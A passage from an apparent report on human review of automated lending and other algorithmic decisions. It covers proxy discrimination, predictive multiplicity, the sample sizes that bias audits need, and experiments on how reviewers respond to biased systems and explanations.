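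If a large difference remains, the lender should find out what the postcode is a proxy for. It might reflect the closure of a local employer, in which case the lender could ask applicants about their own jobs, or it might reflect ethnic origin. An analyst can check how well the postcode alone predicts ethnic origin, and whether it still predicts default among people of the same ethnic origin with similar finances. If it no longer predicts default among them, it was probably a proxy for ethnic origin.

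The lender should also retrain the model without the postcode. If the new model predicts defaults about as well, the lender has a less harmful way to reach the same aim and can no longer call the postcode necessary. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that a search for a less harmful model can succeed because models with similar accuracy may differ in how fairly they treat people.

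According to Coots and colleagues, American courts have accepted only one business aim, creditworthiness, as a justification for disparities in lending. The courts have rejected appeals to "market forces", so a lender could not defend its use of the postcode by pointing out that people in the area have few other places to borrow.

The lender has to do this work in advance and record the result in its standard. If the standard contains no justification for using the postcode, the reviewer should treat the reason as failed.

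### Models that disagree about the applicant

If the lender's model had been trained on a slightly different sample of past loans, or from a different random starting point, it might have been just as accurate overall but approved this applicant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites researchers who call this a "crisis of justifiability", because the applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used the model that refused them.

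Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure such disagreement with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = smaller of (models that approve, models that refuse) ÷ all models

The conflict ratio is 0 if every model gives the same answer and 0.5 if they split evenly. If the lender trains 200 comparable models, and 80 approve the applicant while 120 refuse, the ratio is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40.

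At least 80 of the 200 models are wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* derives a minimum risk of error from this. A lender that picked one of these models at random had at least a 40% chance of picking one that would decide the case wrongly. The result assumes that the inputs are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model.

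The refusal may still be right, since most of the models in the example also produce a refusal. A high conflict ratio seems a better reason to examine a case more closely than to reverse the decision automatically. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations identify such cases and involve a person in deciding them.

Building the comparison models takes less work than one might expect. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained sets of 253 models on US survey data to predict whether people had jobs. There were fewest conflicts when every model learned from the same records, and considerably more when each learned from a random resample. However, they counted any model whose accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best model's, about 78%. A lender could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not equivalent to one with 78%.

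*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that even when many good models exist, their predictions may largely overlap, so they can disagree far less than worst-case analysis suggests.

### Facts the model never considered

The reviewer should also look for relevant facts that the model could not take into account, such as a short illness that caused the loan applicant's defaults. The credit record is accurate and the model may have used it properly, but a lender that knew about the illness might expect the applicant to repay.

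*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* bases this ground for reversal on the principle that people should judge on all available evidence. It proves that extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if an ideal model processes it, but human reviewers are not ideal models. Nobody can rerun the lender's model to find out how much an illness should lower the score, so the applicant has to explain why the illness matters and the reviewer has to weigh it.

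This discretion can let bias back in, because a reviewer may find some applicants' hardships more convincing than others'. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that biased human intervention can produce worse results than full automation. Reviewers can help prevent this by recording the new fact in terms that could apply to anyone, such as "both defaults fell within a documented illness, and the applicant has repaid them in full". Later applicants with the same history should get the same allowance.

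### Upholding, reversing or referring

If the lender's standard does not justify using the postcode, the reviewer should reverse the refusal, because the remaining reasons leave the score below the cut-off. The reviewer should also report its use to the people who maintain the standard, since it will be affecting other applicants.

If the standard contains a defence that covers a case like this one, and nothing else in the file undermines the result, the reviewer can uphold the refusal. A conflict ratio of 0.40, or an illness that the standard doesn't mention, would be a good reason to refer the case to a second reviewer or a senior colleague. Referral prevents the reviewer from inventing a rule for one applicant, but it should have a deadline so that the delay doesn't amount to a refusal.

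The record should contain enough information to reconstruct the decision. Alfrink and colleagues recommend keeping the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules as they were when the system produced the result. The reviewer should add their provisional view, the outcome of each test and the reason for the final decision. A file marked only "upheld" would give an applicant no reasons to challenge and would not help the next reviewer treat a similar case the same way.

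### Why a single file can hide bias

A reviewer could follow this procedure perfectly for a year and still miss a pattern like the one at the bank with two cut-offs. Every refusal may have an accurate and relevant reason, while the evidence of bias is in the files of people the lender approved on the same facts.

A model can also make the same number of mistakes about two groups and still favor one, by approving unreliable borrowers in that group while refusing reliable borrowers in the other. These mistakes are hard to see in individual files because each estimate looks plausible.

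Handling appeals one at a time has the same weakness. Alfrink and colleagues propose that organisations publish appeal cases so that people can compare their treatment with others', and that groups be able to ask for explanations together.

### Comparing approvals and errors

The simplest comparison is between approval rates. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 55% in another, someone should find out why. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment guidelines, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The ratio here is 55 ÷ 60, or about 92%, so the lender would pass even if bias caused the whole gap. A lender can also fail such a test without being biased, because a lower approval rate may reflect a real difference in creditworthiness, as Coots and colleagues point out.

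Comparing false refusal rates avoids that objection. Among the applicants in a group who would have repaid, the false refusal rate is the share the lender turned down. This is closer to the harm a reviewer is trying to prevent, but it is harder to measure because the lender doesn't see whether refused applicants would have repaid. To estimate the rate, the lender could approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, or find out how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

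These measures can conflict even when they are calculated correctly. In the following invented example, the lender refuses 10% of the people in each group who would repay and 80% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 760 (76%) | 620 (62%) |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 80 (10% of those who would repay) | 60 (10% of those who would repay) |
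| Approved, then defaulted | 40 (5.3% of approvals) | 80 (12.9% of approvals) |

The false refusal rates are equal, but the approval rates are 14 percentage points apart. To close that gap, the lender would have to refuse more borrowers in group A who would repay or approve more in group B who would default, and either change would usually make the false refusal rates unequal. Better predictions would not close the gap, because a lender that could foresee every default would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B.

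The default rates are only weak evidence that the lender was too generous to group B. Coots and colleagues describe a lender that estimates every applicant's risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk is below 10%. Its borrowers in different groups could still default at different rates, because one group may have more people just below the limit and another more people far below it.

The conflict also appears in their audit of a US lending platform. A model that corrected the platform's errors about Black borrowers and women would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised it for women by about 1.5. The change would be an improvement if judged by the accuracy of the risk estimates, but a setback if judged only by Black applicants' approvals. An organisation should therefore choose its main measure before seeing the results, and write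 down why.

### Comparing similar applicants

In a matched comparison, reviewers check whether real applicants from different groups who have similar incomes, debts and payment histories got the same decision. This removes some of the differences in creditworthiness that distort a plain comparison of approval rates.

The result depends on which facts the analyst matches. If the analyst leaves out something the lender relied on, such as the size of the loan, differences in that factor may explain a racial gap. But if the model never receives an applicant's race, matching every input is too much, because any two files with identical inputs will get the same score and the comparison will find no racial gap. To test the lender's use of postcodes, the analyst should match applicants on their finances and let the postcodes differ.

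In an altered-copy test, the analyst creates a matched pair by submitting the same file twice with one detail changed. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes an older version in American fair-housing enforcement, where testers from different groups but with similar needs approach the same agent. Researchers later sent employers similar résumés with different names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applied the method to language models, using 1,500 paired mortgage applications with the same finances but names associated with Black or White people.

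Testing altered copies of an application can reveal differences between models that approval rates don't show. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* cites two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every applicant in a dataset, although gender influenced one while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Comparing approval rates for men and women would not distinguish the two models, but changing only the recorded gender could still reveal which one used it. The test can still miss bias that works through a proxy such as postcode.

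### How many cases a comparison needs

Small gaps in approval rates are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a lender's true approval rates are 60% for one group and 55% for another, and a reviewer sees 100 files from each. About one time in four, the disadvantaged group will have at least as many approvals as the other.

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

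Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For 60% and 55%:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

The lender needs about 1,530 applicants from each group, or 3,060 in total. At 20 minutes a file, a reviewer would need 1,020 hours to read them all, or roughly six months of full-time work. Nobody could keep a reliable mental count of approvals by group for that long, and a reviewer who receives only refusals couldn't calculate an approval rate. A computer can count the approvals if the lender keeps the data.

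The number of cases needed to detect a gap between two groups rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Detecting a 10-point gap, between 60% and 50%, takes about 385 cases in each group, while detecting a 2.5-point gap takes about 6,080. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes using this number to measure bias in error rates, with a larger number indicating less bias.

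Some groups are too small for a useful comparison. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) could not estimate approval rates accurately enough for a group of 108 mortgage applicants. If a lender compared 108 people with a very large group approved at 60%, the gap would have to be about 13 percentage points for the lender to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A lender that finds no gap in such a small group can't conclude that its model is fair. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) gives the same warning about studies of student data, which often have too few cases, and suggests pooling data from several institutions.

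Altered-copy tests need large samples too, although pairing removes many irrelevant differences. Arcuschin and colleagues, who searched for factors that language models use but don't mention, calculate that a test with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs could reliably detect a shift of about 4 to 5 points. They used a strict threshold because they tested many factors at once, which makes chance findings more likely.

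*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested how well this kind of audit works by planting known biases in medical triage rankings. When the planted bias shifted rankings by 0.5 positions, the audit estimated a shift of 0.48. When the planted shift was 0.1 positions, the audit estimated 0.08, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no bias.

### Auditing each decision for bias

A group comparison can show that a lender has a problem without identifying the people it wronged. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method that tests each decision separately. An analyst lists the protected characteristics and known proxies among a model's inputs, sets them to the values of the advantaged group, and runs the model again. The difference between the original and new scores measures how much those inputs influenced the result,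 and the method flags the case if the decision changes.

The method would flag the loan if the analyst listed the postcode as a proxy and used the other area as the baseline. The risk score would then fall by 0.13, from 0.60 to 0.47, and the refusal would become an approval. If the score had fallen only to 0.52, the postcode would still have affected it, but the method would not have flagged the case.

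Barach tested the method on two public datasets, one about income and one about criminal risk. In the income data, he treated a prediction of earning more than $50,000 as a decision to advance a job candidate. Of 14,653 test decisions, 0.9% were harmful, meaning the model rejected someone it would have advanced after the reset. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes found 55% of these people, compared with 6% when group membership determined the order of review. Finding 80% of them would have required reviewing 34% of all decisions.

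The method also scored 0.963 at ranking changed decisions above unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This high score is less impressive because Barach defined a changed decision by the same reset that produced the ranking. The two scores for each person already identify every harmful decision under that definition, so an employer could list those decisions directly instead of searching through the largest score changes. He also trained the models himself, with sex, race and age among the inputs, so the results may not apply to a commercial system that uses only subtle proxies for those traits.

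Reviewers also need to check the explanations. In one example, the reset raised a rejected candidate's score by 38.2 points, from 28.1 to 66.3, but the reported effects of sex, age and race added up to only 21.5 points. Both scores came from the system itself, while the reported effects came from a simplified linear model. A reviewer should therefore rely on the change in the decision and treat the reported effects as a rough guide.

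Correcting the flagged decisions raised women's selection rate from about 8% to 45% of men's, still well below the four-fifths threshold. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to inputs he had classed as merit, such as education and working hours, which also carry information about protected characteristics. An organisation that leaves a proxy off the list will miss its effects in every file.

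Organisations must also decide how large a score change should trigger a review. Barach reports, without giving figures, that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another. He recommends setting the threshold separately for each system, using a sample of decisions already labelled by people. A lender that used an employer's threshold could overwhelm its reviewers with harmless cases or miss applicants who were refused loans because of their postcodes.

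## How reviewers behave when they are shown explanations

A reviewer who follows the procedure still has to notice a bad reason, such as the postcode in the loan refusal, and then overrule the system because of it. Researchers who know a system is biased can test both steps by giving people its recommendations and recording what they decide.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants. About a third decided alone, a third received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and a third received them from a discriminatory system.

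*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a shorter paper on the experiment, describes how the researchers first paid 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and chose how much to pay back.

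The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do best. The discriminatory models used age, education, income, an interview score, sex and nationality, while the fair models left out sex and nationality. This lowered the models' accuracy from about 92% to 85% for lending, and from 91% to 85% for hiring. ("Fair" may be generous, since income can carry information about sex. The researchers had tried bias-correction software first but struggled to protect both characteristics at once.)

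Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Those who had a system also saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade, from two minuses to two pluses, beside each fact about the applicant. The researchers used LIME to explain how each fact affected the prediction. With the discriminatory system, a man could have two pluses beside "male" while the woman he was competing with had two minuses beside "female".

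The researchers told one group of participants that the system took sex and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the group with the fair system that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate.

The two groups nevertheless followed their systems equally often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also rated the two systems as equally fair afterwards.

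Reviewers overruled the fair system just as often as the discriminatory one, so they were not reacting to the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this tendency to disregard a system's advice as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people accept the advice blindly. An organisation that saw its staff often overrule a system might still conclude that they were exercising independent judgment.

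### How the systems changed people's choices

Participants who decided alone had biases of their own. When a woman competed with an otherwise similar man, she had about a 54% chance of being selected, 4.2 percentage points above even. Applicants from the participant's own country had an advantage of 3.5 points over foreigners. By comparison, one step up in income added 3.3 points and one step up in interview score added 3.2. All the measured characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in choices, which makes much of the participants' behavior look close to random.

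| | Deciding alone | With the fair system | With the discriminatory system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men and women | Women favoured | No clear preference | Men favoured, mainly by male participants |
| Germans and Italians | German participants favoured Germans | German participants still favoured Germans | Germans favoured |
| Average repayment on a loan of 100 points | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
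| Repayment if participants had followed every recommendation | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Average sums completed by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if participants had followed every recommendation | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The result is clearer for nationality than for sex. The discriminatory system's grades shifted participants' choices towards Germans, and the change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. The grades had only a marginal influence on choices between men and women. The two publications also describe the overall result for sex differently. The conference paper reports a new bias against women, while one part of the longer report describes a reduction in the existing bias against men. The longer report finds the reversal from bias against men to bias against women mainly among male participants.

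Before seeing any applicants, 51% of participants said they preferred men and 60% said they preferred Germans. These preferences affected choices by about the same amount in all three groups, regardless of whether the system was fair or discriminatory. This counts against the fear that prejudiced reviewers will use a fair system to discriminate more precisely, but it also means the fair system did not restrain them.

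### What the JRC participants had reason to do

Participants had little incentive to correct the discrimination. The researchers paid lenders according to what one of their chosen borrowers had repaid, and recruiters according to how many sums one of their chosen workers had completed. Nobody earned anything for treating applicants fairly. In fact, the recommendations of the discriminatory system would have earned participants more than those of the fair one if they had followed them. (Some of that advantage may be artificial, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people that participants later chose between.)

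Not all participants thought discrimination was unacceptable. They rated how acceptable it was in the experiment to choose someone because of their sex, on a scale from 1 for "never" to 4 for "always". The average was between 2.1 and 2.2, close to "rarely". A reviewer who thinks sex is occasionally a fair reason has no reason to object when a system uses it. The experiment gave participants no standard for overriding the system. A written standard with a permitted-ground test would have established whether sex was an acceptable reason before they began reviewing.

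Thirteen of the participants later discussed their choices in interviews and small workshops. They saw it as their role to represent their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary of the research, also calls for guidelines on when and how to override recommendations. (Thirteen volunteers can't speak for 1,411 people, but a request for clearer rules is easy to believe from people who had none.)

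The experiment differs from a real review in several ways. Participants earned only a few euros, and no applicant could lose a home or a career because of a bad decision. Participants chose the better of two applicants, whereas a loan reviewer decides whether one refusal should stand. The explanations also showed a minus sign beside the word "female", which few lenders would print. This made the discrimination much easier to see than it would usually be, but participants had less reason to act on it than a reviewer whose employer could face a lawsuit.

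### Recognising bias when it works through a proxy

A reviewer looking at the loan refusal sees a postcode, and nothing in the breakdown connects it to ethnic origin. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared this kind of hidden bias with open bias. They asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would repay on time, using records from the lending website Prosper. They added either the borrower's sex or university to each record. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university acted as a proxy for sex. The researchers trained the models to be biased against women or people who had attended women's colleges.

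Every participant judged ten borrowers, five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. The women's rate (40%) was 67% of the men's (60%), which would fail the four-fifths rule. Some participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart showing how strongly each fact had pushed the prediction towards timely or late repayment. The researchers did not mention fairness at this stage because they wanted to see whether people would notice the bias unprompted.

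The charts helped people recognise that the model was unfair when one of the bars was for sex, but not when it was for university. In both cases, however, people who saw the charts went along with the biased predictions more, and their own decisions became less fair. This may be because most of the bars in such a chart represent sensible factors, such as the size of the loan, which make the whole prediction seem convincing. If so, testing each factor separately could help.

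Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model made favourable predictions for women at less than 80% of the rate for men. In the university version, some participants also learned how strongly each university was associated with women, while others received only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more borrowers.

In the university version, participants recognised the unfairness significantly better if they learned about both the bias and the link between university and sex. Those who received only the general warning also improved, but only if they had the charts. Both groups then predicted timely repayment for more of the disadvantaged borrowers, which made their decisions fairer. In the version that showed sex, the disclosure did little to raise awareness of the bias because many participants had already noticed it.

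Some of this improvement may have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted to see, since the disclosure was the first mention of fairness. The experiment measured fairness by comparing the rates of favourable predictions for men and women. Participants could improve on that measure by becoming more lenient towards all women, including those who would not repay, so it doesn't show that they corrected the right cases.

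Even so, the experiment suggests an inexpensive change to the loan file. The lender could print, next to the postcode's +0.12, how closely postcodes in that area correlate with ethnic origin and how approval rates differ between groups. The reviewer would then have some reason to question the postcode, which otherwise looks like any other factor in the score.

### Earlier findings on explanations and fairness

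Several earlier experiments help explain why recognising unfairness doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. Goyal and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Jonathan Dodge and colleagues found that people noticed unfair differences between cases more easily when the explanation showed how similar people had fared. Explanations of how each feature influenced decisions made people more confident that they understood the system and more inclined to think it fair. This fits the argument for showing reviewers comparable approvals alongside the refusal they are reviewing.

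Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues found that people thought a system less fair when an explanation highlighted a protected characteristic. Those who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even when overriding made the combined decisions of person and system less fair. Suppose a reviewer distrusts a lending model because it uses sex and starts reversing its decisions freely. If some of those reversals turn sound approvals of women into refusals, the reviewer harms the people they meant to help, even though the distrust was justified.

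In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, explanations led participants to make more unfair decisions, and the effect lasted after the researchers removed both the model's predictions and the explanations. If reviewers learn a model's bias by repeatedly reading its explanations, they could remain biased even after the organisation replaces the model.

### Showing people how biased the system is

Most explanations show why a system reached a result and leave the reviewer to work out whether it is biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried showing the bias itself. Earlier work they cite gave them some reason to try a different kind of explanation. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but became no more accurate. Zhang and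 colleagues found that explanations could make joint decisions less accurate.

The researchers recruited 48 Americans without relevant expertise, half of them Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from real records in Broward County, Florida. The researchers reused each history for Black and White, male and female candidates with different names, ages and photographs, so race and sex did not predict who would reoffend.

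Each participant made parole decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and with both a recommendation and a bias display. The display had a vertical line marking how biased the system was and against whom, and bars showing how much each fact contributed to that bias.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real system. They made the recommendations right as often as wrong, with no bias towards any group, and filled in the displays with random numbers. This gave them precise control over what participants saw. The experiment could test whether a warning about bias changes people's own judgments, but not whether people catch a biased recommendation, because the recommendations were not biased.

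Daish and colleagues measured bias by the gap between how well each participant judged one group and how well they judged the other. By that measure, participants were fairest with the display:

| | Deciding alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap between Black and White candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
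| Average accuracy gap between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Average gap from chance alone | About 27 points | About 19 points | About 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report significant improvements over unaided judgment on most of their measures, but describe the display's benefit over recommendations alone as marginal. The gap in how often participants denied parole to Black and White candidates, for example, was 27 points when they decided alone, 19 with recommendations and 14 with the display.

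The last row of the table gives reason to doubt even the larger improvement. It is calculated for an imaginary participant who has no bias and gets 60% of decisions right. With eight decisions, this person judges four Black and four White candidates, and getting three right in one group and two in the other produces a gap of 25 points. With 32 decisions, there are 16 candidates in each group, so lucky and unlucky guesses tend to even out and the gap shrinks.

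The accuracy gaps in the experiment are close to what chance would produce, or smaller. Daish and colleagues checked for this problem with a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect. They also measured the size of each gap without its direction, so that participants with opposite biases would not cancel each other out. But this also makes chance gaps add up, because a lucky guess in either direction counts as bias. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the display has any effect.

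Another result has a similar weakness. The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with the display. But half of the candidates had reoffended, and participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition, so more than half of the pooled denials must have been correct even when people decided alone. The 45% is an average of individual scores, which can be misleading when some people deny parole only once or never in eight cases.

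The display did not noticeably change how much people relied on the recommendations. They agreed with 58.9% of them without the display and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The display did lower the average score on a standard usability questionnaire, from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues regard this as a high degree of understanding, but a reviewer who misidentifies the disadvantaged group in two cases out of five could easily adjust a decision in the wrong direction.

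### Which remedies have measurable effects

In the JRC experiment, changing the system made a clearer difference than telling people about its faults. Participants stopped favouring women when the researchers removed sex from the inputs. Those who learned that their system might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as those who learned that theirs would not. However, German participants using the fair system still favoured Germans, even though the researchers had also removed nationality from the inputs.

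Disclosures changed decisions in the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues, which may seem to conflict with the JRC result. This may be because the information was more specific. Participants learned that the model's favourable predictions fell below a stated threshold for women, and some learned which universities were associated with women. A reviewer can do much less with a statement like "This system takes sex into account". The two studies also differed in participants and pay, so comparing them can't establish which kind of warning works best. Organisations that want to warn reviewers should still prefer measured facts about the system to a general caution.

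Asking reviewers to write down their reasons may not be enough to keep their decisions fair. In the lending experiment, participants had to explain in their own words why they agreed or disagreed with the model on four of every ten borrowers. Seeing explanations of the model's predictions still made their decisions less fair. Since every participant had to write reasons, the experiment can't show whether the bias would have been worse without that requirement.

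A second reviewer might help too. Daish and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups reduced the influence of social bias and made more accurate decisions, but also evidence that a group's wish to agree can override its concern for accuracy. Two reviewers who record their views separately before talking would feel less pressure to agree, though they could still share a prejudice.

The JRC, lending and parole experiments did not test several other common proposals. None compared people who judged the file before seeing the system's output with people who saw the output first, and none measured the effect of a forced pause or training. They therefore provide no evidence for or against the recommendation to read the loan file with the score hidden, which rests on research on automation bias. The experiments also showed people grades and charts, and a fluent paragraph from a language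 model might persuade reviewers more or give them more to question.

None of the three experiments gave participants a written standard of justifiability either, which limits what they can show about whether reviewers can judge reasons. A researcher could test such a standard by adapting the JRC experiment. Half of the professionals would receive the six tests, and everyone would review the same refusals, some with a bad reason that had changed the outcome and some with only good reasons. If the standard works, the half with the tests should reverse more of the bad refusals without reversing more of the good ones. The researcher would need to pay participants for correct reviews, since a bonus for picking profitable borrowers would reward them for ignoring the standard.

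### What the people affected think of human intervention

People who are subject to automated decisions may value a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to imagine that their city was using AI to find illegal holiday rentals, as Amsterdam had proposed to do. Each participant read one of two versions. In the first, the system evaluated a reported property and the city sent the owner a warning letter based on its output. In the second, a civil servant evaluated the system's output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter.

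Participants thought much better of the arrangement with the civil servant. Human involvement accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings of the decision-maker's ability and 24% of the variation in ratings of its integrity. It also raised ratings of the process's fairness by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. The ability and integrity ratings could statistically account for this increase, which suggests that people thought the process was fairer because they saw the decision-maker as more competent and principled. But participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so their general impression of the process may have shaped every answer.

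The researchers also asked about benevolence, roughly whether the decision-maker cared about the interests of the people it judged. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was −1.68 for the automated process and −0.49 with a civil servant, both below the midpoint. People who agreed with the city's rental policy rated the decision-maker's integrity slightly higher. An applicant who objects to a lender's rules may therefore distrust even a careful reviewer who applies them correctly.

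Participants read about either a system that checked a property against a set of conditions or one that calculated a probability, and the kind of system made no clear difference to how they rated the decision-maker's integrity. Yet a reviewer can follow a list of conditions far more easily than a probability from an opaque model. Regulators may have to reward organisations for using readable models if the public does not.

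According to Yurrita and colleagues, two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between fully automated decisions and those with a human in the process. In one, a person supervised every decision by the system, and in the other, a person handled only cases where the system was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the civil servant in their own study seemed more effective because the system only flagged properties and the civil servant made the decision. The studies also differed in their questions and methods, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

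A cynical lender could take advantage of this, because an applicant may consider the process fairer if the refusal letter states that a member of staff made the final decision, whether or not that person noticed anything wrong. Yurrita and colleagues measured only how people judged a hypothetical process, and no participant had a property that was wrongly flagged. The EDPS, by contrast, considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

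Having experienced professionals make every final decision did not prevent discrimination in the JRC experiment. They often rejected the system's advice, but Italian applicants were still less likely to be chosen when the professionals used the discriminatory system.

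## Reviewing decisions in large numbers

The professionals in the JRC experiment each judged 12 pairs of applicants. A large lender or insurer may refuse thousands of people a month, and its reviewers have to find the few wrong refusals among many sound ones. They have less time for each file, and even a slight tendency to overrule sound refusals can produce more mistakes than the review corrects.

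### The arithmetic of one month

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants in a month, 500 of them wrongly. (These figures and the rates below are assumptions, not estimates from a real lender.) At six minutes a file, reviewing every refusal takes 1,000 hours, a month's work for about six full-time reviewers. At 30 seconds a file, it takes about 83 hours, or about half a month's work for one reviewer.

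Suppose also that the reviewers reverse 40% of the wrong refusals (the catch rate) and 5% of the sound ones (the false reversal rate). They correct 200 wrong refusals, miss 300, and overturn 475 of the 9,500 sound refusals. Only 200 of their 675 reversals, about 30%, are right.

The lender had 500 wrong decisions before the review and has 775 after it. The review can still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least about 2.4 times as bad (475 ÷ 200) as a loan to someone who can't repay it.

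The share of reversals that are right depends on three quantities:

share right = c × w ÷ [c × w + f × (1 − w)]

Here c is the catch rate, f is the false reversal rate and w is the share of refusals that are wrong. In the table, only one of them changes at a time.

| Change | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals missed | Sound refusals overturned | Share of reversals that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
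| None | 200 | 300 | 475 | 30% |
| Catch rate of 80% | 400 | 100 | 475 | 46% |
| False reversal rate of 1% | 200 | 300 | 95 | 68% |
| 1,000 wrong refusals | 400 | 600 | 450 | 47% |
| 100 wrong refusals | 40 | 60 | 495 | 7% |

The false reversal rate has the largest effect on total errors because there are 19 sound refusals for every wrong one. A change of one percentage point in that rate affects 95 outcomes, while the same change in the catch rate affects five. But only a higher catch rate helps more of the wrongly refused applicants. A lender that judges reviewers by how often their reversals are right could end up with very cautious reviewers who leave most of the bias in place.

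Review time affects both rates, although it isn't in the formula. A reviewer can't apply six tests to each reason in 30 seconds. If the catch rate fell to 10% and the false reversal rate stayed at 5%, nine reversals in ten would be mistakes. A hurried reviewer is perhaps more likely to uphold every decision, which would produce no false reversals but also correct no biased decisions.

### Attention when errors are rare

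A reviewer who reads ten files an hour at this lender will come across a wrong refusal about once every two hours. Psychologists have found that people often overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

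In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. This suggests that many had pressed "no" out of habit and noticed the tool a moment too late. The same habit probably affects people reviewing loan files, though the percentages don't carry over, because a reviewer may look straight at a bad reason and not recognise it. Letting reviewers reopen a file they have just closed would take little effort.

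Long sessions make this worse. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. An organisation can schedule breaks and vary reviewers' tasks. It can also mix in old files with known errors, so that reviewers see wrong decisions more often and the organisation can measure how many they catch.

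### Choosing which decisions to review

If the lender can't afford 1,000 hours of review a month, it has to decide which refusals a person will read.

| Cases a person reviews | What the review can find | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All refusals | Any error that a single file reveals | Applicants the model favoured, and errors that reviewers overlook in haste |
| A random sample | How often the lender's refusals are wrong | Most of the individual errors, and problems in small groups |
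| Appeals only | Facts the model lacked, such as an illness | People who don't know they have grounds to object, or can't spare the time |
| Uncertain cases | Close calls | Confident mistakes |
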